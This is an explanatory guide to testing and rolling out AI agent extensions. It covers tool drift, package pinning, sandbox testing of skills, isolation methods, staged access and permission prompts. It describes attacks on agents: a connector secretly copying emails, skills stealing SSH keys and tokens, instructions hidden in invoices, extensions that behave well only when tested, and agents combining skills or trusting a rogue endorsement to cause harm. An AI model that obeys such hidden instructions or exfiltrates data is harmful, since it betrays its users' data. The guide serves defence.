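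Suppose an administrator approves a remote email connector on 1 March, and the developer adds a line like the one in postmark-mcp on 1 April:

| | 1 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Description | "Sends an email from your account" | "Sends an email from your account" |
| Inputs | Recipient, subject, text | Recipient, subject, text |
| What the server does | Sends the email to the recipient | Sends the email to the recipient and a copy to the developer |
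| What the server returns | "Sent" | "Sent" |

The snapshot contains the first three rows, which are identical on both dates. A scan of the definitions would find no difference, so the administrator would have nothing to approve.

Testing a tool's responses can detect some hidden changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records how a trusted tool answers a set of test inputs, then repeats some of them later and compares the answers. Over eleven weeks, seven of 59 tools on 16 real servers changed their answers even though their version numbers stayed the same. Nothing indicated malice, and three of the seven were weather tools whose providers had updated their content.

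In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced genuine tools with versions that returned wrong values. The wrong values affected 15 of an agent's 16 tasks without the check and nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose faults did not show up on any test input. A full check can also take up to 512 calls per tool.

Even a perfect comparison of responses would miss the stolen emails, because the server returns "Sent" on both dates. An email log might reveal the copies if the server sends them through the user's own account, which is why Koi advised postmark-mcp's victims to search their logs. If the server instead saves each message on the developer's machine, the user has no log of the copies to search.

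### Pinning a downloaded package

A downloaded package gives the user more control because the code is on the user's own computer and stays the same until someone updates it. Three techniques help keep the code unchanged.

A version pin restricts the installer to one exact version. By default, npm accepts a range. The setting `^1.0.15` allows any later version below 2.0.0, including the malicious 1.0.16, which a pin to `1.0.15` would have blocked.

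A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If a user records the hash of a reviewed package, the installer can reject any file that does not match, even one with the same name and version number.

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It uses the same kind of key pair that the MCP Registry uses to check domains. A signature would not have stopped the update to postmark-mcp, because its developer could have signed version 1.0.16 as validly as the earlier ones. But a user who expected Postmark's own signature would have seen that even the first version lacked it.

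Pinning a package does not pin the other components it needs. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year of npm updates. Pinning direct dependencies reduced the number of components that could update automatically in small projects, but increased it in projects with more than about 498 dependencies. When pinned packages need conflicting versions of the same component, npm installs several copies, and each copy can bring in further components that update automatically.

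Chen and colleagues observed a harmless example of this. Three of their seven changed tools began to return different error messages after a reinstallation, although the servers' version numbers had not changed. A component the servers relied on had moved to a newer version.

He et al. recommend a lock file, which records the exact version of every component, including indirect ones. Whoever runs the final application needs their own lock file, because if the developer of an MCP server locks its components and publishes the server on npm, people who install it do not inherit the lock.

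These techniques work only for code that the user downloads, and a pinned local server can still call a remote service that changes. A pinned local version of the invoice connector runs fixed code but can open the tax folder, while a remote version cannot reach the folder but may change at any time.

### The cost of waiting

Keeping an old version also keeps its bugs. For example, the invoice server returned a batch of invoices to anyone who guessed the batch number. If the developer fixes this in version 1.0.16, a user pinned to 1.0.15 still has the flaw. Researchers found that pinning left projects with more outdated components and more known vulnerabilities. They still worry more about malicious updates, though these are less common, because a malicious update can do harm immediately, while many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit.

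Most fixes to a remote server reach every user on the next call, whatever the snapshot contains, because the developer corrects the code on the server. Most attacks would arrive just as quickly for the same reason. A fix is delayed when it also changes the tool's definition.

Suppose the developer closes the invoice flaw by requiring a secret code along with the batch number. In a ChatGPT workspace with the old snapshot, the agent's calls omit the code and fail until an administrator approves the new definition. OpenAI tells developers of public plugins to keep their servers compatible with the approved definition until the new one is live. That avoids failed calls, but the flaw remains as long as the server accepts requests without the code. Daily scans could shorten the wait for approval to about a day, compared with the two weeks that the developer on the forum reported.

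As a compromise, users can delay ordinary updates by a week or two and install security fixes immediately. Koi exposed postmark-mcp eight days after the malicious release, so a two-week delay would have protected its users. But He et al. cite earlier research in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be reported and removed, and few users would wait that long. An attacker can also describe a malicious update as a security fix, so someone still has to read the code.

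Simulations by He and colleagues suggest that a few people could do much of that reading for everyone. If the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update, the average reach of a malicious update would fall by about 30%. It would fall by about 76% if npm also let those packages pass their locked versions on to users. Both figures assume that the maintainers review updates without delay and never miss a malicious one.

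## How is an unvetted extension tested in a sandbox?

A reviewer can read an invoice skill and find an instruction to install a "PDF component" without learning what the component does. To find out, a tester can run the skill on an isolated machine that holds only fake invoices and passwords. Security researchers call this detonation. It works for skills, plugins and local MCP servers because the tester has their code. The code behind a remote connector stays on the developer's machines, so testers have to use a weaker method.

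*The Devil Wears Markdown* measures how much a sandbox run improves detection of malicious skills. A language model classified 140 skills, 80 of them malicious, using varying amounts of evidence. Its performance was measured by F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.70 from the skill's files alone and 0.85 from the files and the record of a sandbox run. Adding the results of a pattern scan raised the score to 0.89. With all three, the model caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 benign ones.

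### A test run from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to test an invoice skill before its staff use it on real mail. A thorough test, assembled from the methods of several research teams, would go like this:

1. The tester downloads one version of the skill with all its components and records a hash of each file. Otherwise nobody can check later whether the version in use is the one that passed.
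2. The tester builds an isolated machine and installs the agent and the skill on it. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, start a fresh virtual machine from the same stored image for every run, so each run begins in the same state.
3. The tester adds synthetic files, such as invented invoices and a made-up customer list, and honeypot credentials. These are fake keys and passwords that look real but open nothing. If each one is unique, the tester can recognise it in outgoing traffic and knows which file it came from.
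4. The tester limits the network to addresses that the task needs, such as an exchange-rate service, and records every attempt to reach others.
5. The tester switches on tracing of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address.
6. The agent performs realistic tasks, such as adding up the unread invoices, several times with different files and wording.
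7. The agent performs the same tasks from the same starting state without the skill. This is the control run.
8. The tester compares what the skill did with its description. Adding up invoices explains why it opened the invoices, but not why it opened a file of passwords.
9. The tester copies out the records and destroys the machine, since the skill may have left something harmful on it.

Tracing is necessary because the agent's own log omits much of what its commands do. Bühler and colleagues describe a citation-checking skill altered to include an instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The agent's log shows one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private SSH key and connected to an outside server. The trace therefore has to cover every program that the agent starts, and every program that those programs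 start.

The agent's written output is also weak evidence. If the agent reports that it refused to send a password, *The Devil Wears Markdown* does not count that as an attempt to send one. But if the skill's own files contain the instruction to send the password, that instruction can count as evidence of the skill author's intent, even though the agent refused.

If the sandbox's network restrictions block the download of the fake PDF component, the tester sees the attempt but doesn't learn what the component does. If the sandbox allows the download, the malware could contact its operator or attack other machines. One compromise is to redirect the traffic to a server that the tester controls.

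Testers must also choose whether to let other harmful actions run. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the agent skips steps such as running an unknown download, and records what it skipped and why. Bühler and colleagues let the attack run to the end, because blocking a step also prevents every later step that depends on it. Their approach reveals more, but it needs a sandbox that malware cannot easily escape.

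### What each kind of isolation protects

Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the program under test from the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files, memory and hardware.

A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own view of files and running processes. But all containers on a machine still share the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a single flaw in that kernel therefore affects them all.

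gVisor, a tool from Google, gives each sandbox a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. This kernel handles most system calls itself, so fewer of them reach the host's kernel. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), gVisor isolates programs less strongly than a full virtual machine because it still depends on the host's operating system. Some programs also fail to run in it, because it does not support every system call.

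A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. According to *ClawLess* (2026), containers and gVisor rely on software alone for isolation, while virtual machines also use isolation features built into the processor. To escape, a malicious program would have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the machine. Bühler and colleagues use Firecracker, a monitor that simulates very few devices and so gives an attacker less to exploit. It starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds, so it is practical to use a new one for every test. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon uses Firecracker to run customers' code in two of its cloud services.

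WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes how such a program runs inside a small virtual machine that strictly limits which memory it can use. The program can call only the functions that the host gives it, so a currency converter might get no access to files. WebAssembly is probably a poor fit for testing a whole skill, because many skills run shell commands and Python scripts that expect a normal operating system.

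| Isolation | What separates the program from the host | What an escape would usually need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Separation features in the shared kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel or a careless setting | Weakest protection of the host |
| gVisor | A second kernel for each sandbox | A flaw in gVisor or in the parts of the host it relies on | Some programs do not run |
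| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and simulated hardware | A flaw in the virtual machine monitor | Uses more memory and computing power |
| WebAssembly | A small runtime with strict memory limits | A flaw in the runtime or in a function the host provides | Programs must be compiled for it |

All four protect the host, but not what the tester puts inside the sandbox. If the tester uses a real mailbox password, a malicious skill can send it to any address the network rules allow without escaping the sandbox. It can also attack any vulnerable service that the sandbox can reach over the network. gVisor's *Security Model* therefore warns that a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture". Fake credentials and a short list of permitted addresses matter even in the strongest virtual machine.

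### From 98,380 skills to 157

Running a skill takes longer than scanning it, so large studies often scan first and run only the suspicious skills. Liu and colleagues did this for their January 2026 survey:

| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | |
| Matched at least one suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed at least one warning sign when run | 762 | 17.8% |
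| Confirmed as malicious by reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The scan looked for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords or instructions hidden in comments. The researchers then ran all 4,287 candidates in Docker containers with 2 GB of memory and fake API and SSH keys, and monitored network traffic, system calls and files. Each run stopped after 60 seconds.

They started each skill in the ways its documentation described, and a language model invented further requests, including unusual and hostile ones. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs. The researchers looked for four warning signs:

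- a fake credential leaving the container
- unexplained network activity, such as a connection to an undocumented address
- disguised code that unpacked itself
- an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights

Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills that showed a sign. They read each skill's logs and code, compared its behaviour with its documentation, and rated their confidence that it was malicious from one to three. A skill counted as malicious only if both rated it at least two. They disagreed on nine skills and settled those with further evidence, such as network recordings. The registries later removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious.

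The other 605 skills that showed a warning sign were mostly legitimate, such as password managers and security testing tools. Even among skills that already looked suspicious, a warning sign in the sandbox was wrong, or at least unproven, about four times in five, so the review was an essential part of the test.

The study also shows that a short run can miss a lot. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged that 4.9% were legitimate security tools and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work. The remaining 93.2% contained what they call dormant triggers, code that waits for a condition that did not occur within the 60 seconds.

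If that sample is representative, about 3,850 candidates contained dormant triggers, roughly 25 times the number of confirmed malicious skills. The paper calls them both "dormant malware" and "potential threats", but harmless programs can also contain such triggers, such as code that runs only on the first day of the month. If every dormant trigger hid an attack, about 4% of the collected skills would be malicious instead of 0.16%, and the test cannot determine where in that range the true figure lies.

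The study also did not show that the 94,093 skills left out of the main test were safe. The researchers ran about 160 of them separately to assemble 150 benign examples for measuring their accuracy, and replaced 12 because the two reviewers disagreed. This suggests that a clean scan was not always enough to establish that a skill was safe, though it doesn't mean the 12 were malicious.

### Running every skill once

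Pandey and colleagues avoided this gap by running all but three of their 6,309 skills, whether or not they looked suspicious. The sandbox had no open internet access, and its agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. For most skills, a Gemini model then assessed the recording. In three runs, the researchers classed an attempt to send data out as theft.

Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the researchers saw only 518, about one in twelve, use a shell. They attribute the gap to each session using only a few of a skill's functions. For example, an invoice skill might start its script only for scanned PDFs, so a test with plain-text invoices would not show it using the shell.

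Even the figure of one in twelve is weak evidence about the skills themselves, because the researchers ran most skills only once, without a control. In a smaller group with control runs, the agent also used a shell every time without the skill. To filter out the agent's own habits, the researchers ignored any program or tool that appeared with at least half of all skills. This filter removes what the agent does in nearly every run, but would miss something it does in one run out of five.

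The 518 may also come from how the study processed its data. Exactly 518 skills read environment settings, as the agent always did in the control runs. Exactly 518 skills also went through a different language model during the file analysis. The paper does not say whether these are the same skills. If they are, the one-in-twelve figure reflects how the researchers handled one batch, not how often skills use a shell.

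Single sandbox runs added little to the search for malicious skills. Of the 336 skills flagged as possible threats, file analysis alone flagged 292, the sandbox run alone flagged 33, and both flagged only 11. The runs produced only three kinds of threat warning, and the researchers already knew that two of them caused false alarms.

The runs were more useful for detecting exposure. They revealed risks, such as data moving somewhere unexpected, in 708 skills where file analysis had found none. Only file analysis found risks in another 1,653 skills, and both methods found risks in 978. Some problems are visible only in the files. For example, one family of skills had a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings, but the agent never ran it because none of the skills' instructions mentioned it.

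### Decoys and control runs

A tester who has read the extension's files can design tasks to trigger any behavior that looks suspicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes, for example, a skill that seems able to read an SSH key and send it elsewhere. The tester asks the agent to do an ordinary task with a private code repository, which could plausibly require a key, and watches what happens to a fake key.

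Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, combine this with control runs. Their system reads a skill's files, writes a task for each behaviour that looks excessive, and adds a decoy that could trigger it. It then runs the task four times, with and without the skill and with and without the decoy. For an invoice skill that seems to collect passwords, the results might be:

| | Ordinary mailbox | Mailbox and a fake password file |
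|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | Agent reads the invoices | Agent reads the invoices |
| With the skill | Agent reads the invoices | Agent reads the invoices, then sends the password file to an outside address |

Theft occurs only when the skill and the decoy are both present, so the skill is very likely the cause. If the agent had also sent the file without the skill, the agent or the task would be at fault. The system reports a skill as unsafe only if it completes an action that its advertised purpose does not require; merely opening the decoy does not count. If the test never reaches the suspected behaviour, the system records the result as "unresolved" rather than as a pass.

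According to its text, oura-briefing, a real skill, asks users for confirmation before it deletes temporary files. A reviewing tool that only read the skill accepted this as true. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the skill without giving confirmation, and the skill deleted them. In a run without the skill, the files remained. SkillSentry labelled the skill malicious, although a careless author could easily have written the same code.

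Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the control runs raised the share of benign skills wrongly flagged from 3.2% to 10.0%, and removing the decoys lowered the average F1 score from 0.96 to 0.85. Performance fell most when the system ran skills without first reading their files. It then caught only 8% of the malicious skills in one test set and 4% in another, because ordinary tasks rarely triggered the hidden behaviour. If a company tries out a skill in a sandbox and sees nothing wrong, that is therefore only weak evidence that the skill is safe.

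On *MalSkillBench*, skill-vetter, a scanner that only reads the files, scored slightly higher than the full SkillSentry system (0.97 against 0.96). The sandbox was much more useful against malicious skills rewritten to fool scanners. On those, SkillSentry averaged 0.93 and the best scanners 0.80.

SkillSentry needs more time and computation to reach this accuracy. On a sample of 200 skills, it took about two minutes per skill, compared with 22 seconds for skill-vetter, and its language model read about 60 times as much text. A language model also simulates parts of the test environment, so a real service might respond differently and trigger different behavior.

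### How many runs are enough?

An agent can do the same task differently each time. Bühler and colleagues ran a citation-checking task three times with one model. In two runs the agent opened only one of the skill's 14 files, and in the third it opened two and also tried several search engines. A harmful script among the other 12 files would never have run.

They also tested five kinds of attack hidden in skills, running each five times, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs. Attacks written as plain instructions are especially unpredictable, because they work only if the agent obeys them. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills for *MalSkillBench*, they rewrote each failed attempt up to three times. After these rewrites, 94.5% of the attacks in code had passed the sandbox check, compared with 75.8% of those in instructions. The second figure includes attacks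 that the agent refused.

A simple formula shows how much repetition helps. Let q be the probability that a harmful behaviour appears in one run. A single run misses it with probability 1 − q. If the runs are independent, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

For a behaviour that appears in one run out of five, q is 0.2. One run finds it 20% of the time, five runs find it 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% of the time, and fourteen runs find it 96% of the time. Rarer behaviours need far more runs:

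| Probability per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 14 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 96% | 14 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 10% | 25% | 149 |

The formula also shows that a few clean runs prove little. A behaviour that appears in 45% of runs would still be absent from all five test runs about one time in twenty.

A sandbox test also has to detect harmful behaviour when it occurs. The monitoring rules that Bühler and colleagues used caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, and raised no alarms in 25 runs without the malicious instruction. In all four missed attacks, a script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a tool for managing code. The change would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address, which it never did during the test.

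More runs would not have helped with that attack, because the rules could not recognise it. Across all five kinds of attack, the rules caught 14 attacks in 25 runs, which suggests an average q of 0.56 and a 98% chance of detection in five runs. But all 14 catches came from the 20 runs of the other four kinds. If each of those four has a q of 0.7 and the Git attack has a q of zero, five runs would detect only about 80% of attacks drawn equally from the five kinds. Using an average q overstates the chance of detection whenever some behaviours are much harder to trigger or recognise than others.

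The runs may also not be independent. Suppose the invoice skill steals only invoices above $10,000, and the test mailbox contains none. Fourteen runs with that mailbox are little better than one, since they all miss the theft for the same reason. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the amounts, file types, dates and wording, and by keeping some machines for a second session before destroying them. Some extensions also behave well whenever they detect a test, and repeating the same test does not catch them.

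### Remote connectors

A tester can isolate the agent that calls a remote invoice connector, but not the connector, because its code runs elsewhere. The tester sees only what goes into the connector and what comes back. The same limit applies to a local MCP server that passes its work to a remote service.

The usual substitute for a real account is a test account filled with invented data, like the one developers supply to OpenAI's reviewers. A company that wants an independent test should create its own account, so that the developer cannot recognise it.

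For the invoice connector, the company could open a new mailbox under an ordinary-looking name and fill it with made-up invoices, personal messages and a fake password. It could also include an email address that it uses nowhere else. The tester connects the mailbox as any user would, asks for several invoice totals, and then checks:

- whether the totals are right and the responses contain only the invoices requested
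- whether the agent had to send the connector more of the conversation than the task needed
- whether the mailbox contains sent, changed or deleted messages that nobody asked for
- which messages the connector opened, if the mail service keeps a log of this

These checks can expose a connector that opens every message to find three invoices, but they can't detect copying that happens on the developer's own machines.

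The planted details may reveal such copying later. If spam arrives at the unique address, or somebody tries the fake password, the data has probably leaked, and the connector is an obvious suspect. But a developer who quietly stores the invoices, or ignores the password, would leave no sign, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety for a remote connector than for a skill that the tester can trace. The test does at least keep the company's real mail from the developer.

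## How does a tested extension get access to real data?

An extension that passes a sandbox test may still be harmful, because the test can miss rare behaviour and anything that happens on a remote developer's machines. A company that connects the extension straight to its live mailbox is relying on that test to protect the whole mailbox. Starting with a little data and few permissions limits the damage from a mistake and lets the company see how the extension handles real documents, which are messier than invented ones.

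A month without problems is also weak evidence that an extension is safe, because its developer could provide excellent service while secretly copying every invoice. Anthropic's course for administrators bases wider access on need instead. A group starts with read-only access and gets write access once its work clearly requires it and the person responsible for the data risk has agreed.

### Four stages for an invoice connector

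Suppose a 200-person firm wants to use the invoice connector, which runs on its developer's server and which no directory has reviewed. The plan below follows the general pattern in OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) and Anthropic's course, but the details and waiting periods are illustrative.

| | 1. Test account | 2. Read-only | 3. Narrow write access | 4. Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
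| Data | Invented invoices in a new mailbox | Copies of last year's paid utility bills in a separate mailbox | Current supplier invoices in a shared mailbox | As in stage 3 |
| Users | One IT administrator | Three accounts staff | The same three | All eight accounts staff |
| Permission scopes | Read and send | Read | Read and send | Read and send, never delete |
| Network destinations | The connector's address; email only to the firm's test addresses | The connector's address; no web access for the agent | As in stage 2, plus email to two addresses inside the firm | As in stage 3 |
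| Who approves | IT administrator | IT administrator and head of finance | Head of finance; a user confirms each email | Head of finance, again every six months |
| What is logged | Every tool call with its inputs and results; messages opened and sent | As in stage 1, plus who made each request | As in stage 2, plus each confirmation or refusal | As in stage 3, with a monthly check of a sample |
| What moves it forward | Correct totals, no unexplained activity, two weeks without mail to a planted address | A month of correct totals and a weekly need to email them | A month in which a check of the sent emails finds none that was wrong | |
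| What removes it | Any use of a planted address or password | A request for access that no task needs | An email that no user's request explains | Any of these, or three months without use |

The firm uses the test account to repeat the planted-mailbox test inside its own AI workspace, which also tests the workspace's settings. The connector can have all the permissions it might later need, because the mailbox contains no real data.

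The utility bills need their own mailbox because a "read email" scope normally covers everything in an account. OpenAI also advises having pilot users with different levels of access run the same prompts. If a trainee's request returns an invoice that only the head of finance may open, the connector isn't enforcing the firm's permissions.

To begin the third stage, users must sign in again to grant the sending scope. In the fourth, the firm drops the confirmation step but keeps the limit on recipients. An instruction hidden in an invoice could still make the agent email a false payment request to the head of finance, so the firm should keep checking new bank details by phone.

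### What each control stops

With real data, the firm has to worry about instructions hidden in a stranger's invoice and about a dishonest developer. Most of the controls work better against the hidden instructions:

| Control | Against an instruction hidden in an invoice | Against a dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, separate mailbox | Limits what can leak | Limits what can leak |
| Read-only scope | Prevents sending from the mailbox | Prevents sending from the mailbox, but not copying |
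| `send_email` switched off in the AI product | Prevents sending through this connector | No effect if the token still allows sending |
| Limit on recipients | Prevents email to outsiders through this connector | No effect on what the server does afterwards |
| Human confirmation | Works if the user notices | No effect on hidden copying |
| Revocation | Ends further access | Ends further access, but copies remain |

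A scope and a switch therefore protect against different things, even when they seem to do the same job. The mail service enforces the scope against anyone who holds the token, including the developer. The AI product enforces the switch, which only controls what the agent can call. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats them as separate checks, and a firm that wants read-only access should set both.

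### Credentials and network limits

ChatGPT stores long-lived credentials in encrypted form, creates a short-lived access token when a call needs one, and discards it almost immediately. It keeps the credentials and tokens out of the model's prompt, so an injected instruction cannot make the model repeat them. Anthropic keeps connector tokens in an encrypted vault and deletes them when the user disconnects.

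An extension can still read a secret that is hidden from the model. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for diagnosing sign-in problems that sends its stored access token to whatever address the agent supplies. The researchers put their own address in a news feed that another skill monitored. In 11 of 24 runs across two models, the agent passed that address to the sign-in skill, which sent a fake token to the researchers' server.

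A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token, but even an hour is probably enough to copy a small mailbox. A developer's server can also often renew its access without asking the user again.

Limits on outbound connections work for skills and local servers, whose traffic starts on a machine the firm controls, but they do little to restrict a remote connector. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the network limits for Cowork, an agent for office work, do not apply to MCP connections. OpenAI tells organisations to treat anything they send to a custom server as shared with an outside company.

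The extension may then pass the data to other services. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory had tools that probably pass requests to another AI service. Zoom's meeting search, for instance, may send a query to any of twelve subcontractors. Before the second stage, the firm should ask the invoice developer whether its tool does this, though it has no easy way to check the answer.

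OpenAI's Enterprise customers can also limit the values that an agent passes to a tool. For example, an administrator could restrict the "to" field of `send_email` to the firm's own domain. Software enforces this rule, so it still works when the model follows an injected instruction. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which added its hidden recipient after the agent had made an ordinary call.

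### How carefully do people confirm?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

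Anthropic published these results to support a product change, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Staff handling their employer's invoices might take more care. Still, the drop over a session suggests that unnecessary prompts make the important ones less useful.

A permission prompt can also leave out information the user needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

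The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

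Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests were approved.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear.

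The firm can at least keep prompts rare. Suppose its eight accounts staff each give the agent five invoice tasks a day, and each task takes four reads and one email. Confirming every call would mean 200 prompts a day across the team, and confirming only emails would mean 40. By default, Cowork requires approval in each task for connector tools that can write, and it exempts only tools that their developer has annotated as read-only. According to Anthropic, most custom connectors have no annotations, so users must approve their reads as well. An honest developer who forgets the annotations therefore causes the most prompts, and a dishonest one can minimize them by marking every tool read-only. During the first stage, the firm should compare each annotation with what the tool does to the test mailbox.

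A long record of approvals is also a poor reason to move to the fourth stage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. The plan therefore relies on someone comparing the sent emails with what users asked for.

Automated review may do better than tired users. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples designed to defeat it, and the improved classifier missed 7% of them. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. These tests covered programming and browsing, not accounting, and the classifier cannot monitor what happens on a connector's server.

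In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A firm that wants people to confirm each email should check that its settings still require it.

### Revocation

The firm should practise removing the connector before it needs to. An administrator can switch it off in the AI product, but the developer may hold separate access to the mailbox, so the firm should also revoke that access at the mail service. Some services now offer their own controls. Since September 2026, Smartsheet, a work-management company, has let its customers' administrators block individual AI products. According to Smartsheet's *MCP Connector Controls in Admin Center, now generally available!* (2026), a block takes effect at the next authentication, so an active session may continue until then.

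When a ChatGPT administrator disables a connector that came in a plugin, the plugin's skills may stay installed. The firm also cannot delete invoices that the developer has already copied.

Employees may also get around a removal by connecting their work mailbox to a personal AI account. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a setting that blocks this for a company's verified email domain, and *Restrict verified domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes Anthropic's. OpenAI's setting covers only a list of supported services and does not cut off existing connections. An unreviewed invoice connector would probably not be on the list, so the firm should also restrict which outside apps its mail service accepts.

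### What administrators can set

Which stages a firm can enforce depends on its AI product and its plan:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add a custom connector | Administrators and owners; on Enterprise and Edu plans, also members they authorise, though only administrators and owners can publish it to the workspace | An owner |
| Limiting it to some staff | Enterprise and Edu plans | Enterprise plans |
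| Individual actions | Read and write actions on or off; new actions on, off, or on only if they read | Write and delete tools always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked |
| Logs | Requests and responses, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days | For Cowork, tool calls and approval decisions, which the firm can stream to its own monitoring system |

A 200-person firm on ChatGPT Business could test the connector privately but could not publish it to only three people. To limit the pilot to those three, the firm would have to set the mail service to let only their accounts authorise the connector.

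Members can use a connector in Claude only after an owner adds it to the organisation, their role includes it, and they sign in. Roles can tighten the organisation's rules for tools but cannot loosen them. If the connector's provider supports it, owners can authorise the connector centrally instead of having each member sign in. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains how to pilot a connector with one team this way and choose which scopes Claude may request. A small developer of invoicing tools may not support central authorisation.

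ChatGPT's administrators can require confirmation for all actions, only for changes, or only for higher-risk actions. According to OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper, changes made through custom servers always require confirmation. According to its later help pages, confirmation "may" happen, depending on the settings and context. During the first stage, the firm can ask the agent to send an email from the test mailbox and see whether confirmation is required.

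OpenAI recommends setting up log exports before the rollout. Its logging service cannot recover earlier activity, and the 30-day limit is short if the firm discovers a theft months later.

When someone at Dartmouth College, a US university, requests a Claude connector, the IT department checks its security risk and whether it complies with university policy. The review can take up to two weeks. Afterwards, other users can install the connector without another review unless its scope changes.

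Dartmouth treats each connector as a new data pipeline, partly because student records, health data and research each carry legal duties. The IT department also has to verify that the vendor has suitable data agreements, which neither a scanner nor a sandbox can establish. A connector is reviewed again when it requests a new scope, but new tools and changed server code often don't need one, so they can go unreviewed.

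### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose the invoice connector is in its second stage and can only read, and the same staff also have a connector that posts messages to a chat service, including channels that outside clients can see. A reviewer could reasonably approve each one:

| | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice connector, read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
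| Chat connector, posting only | No | No | Yes |
| An agent with both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent with both has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. An instruction in an invoice could make it post the supplier's bank details to a client channel, even though neither developer did anything wrong. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the logic as a theorem. Every skill in a safe combination is safe, because the combination can do everything that each skill can do alone. But safe skills can form an unsafe combination, because together they can do things that no single skill can.

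*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 MCP servers (27.2%) had at least one tool that could be combined with others to steal data, but only two had everything the attack needed. Checking servers one at a time would therefore miss most of the possible combinations.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents combine skills to cause harm, using 150 cases in which one skill finds a target, such as a file, and another can act on it. Agents caused harm in 1.4% of trials when they had only the acting skill and in 33.6% when they had both, although the request did not ask for anything harmful. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

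A model that resists one kind of combination of skills can fail completely at another. Another test measured whether agents would install a harmful skill after a review skill had endorsed it. Claude Opus 4.5 never installed the harmful skill without the endorsement, but installed it in all 401 trials with the endorsement. A firm that adds a "security checker" skill could therefore make its agent less careful.

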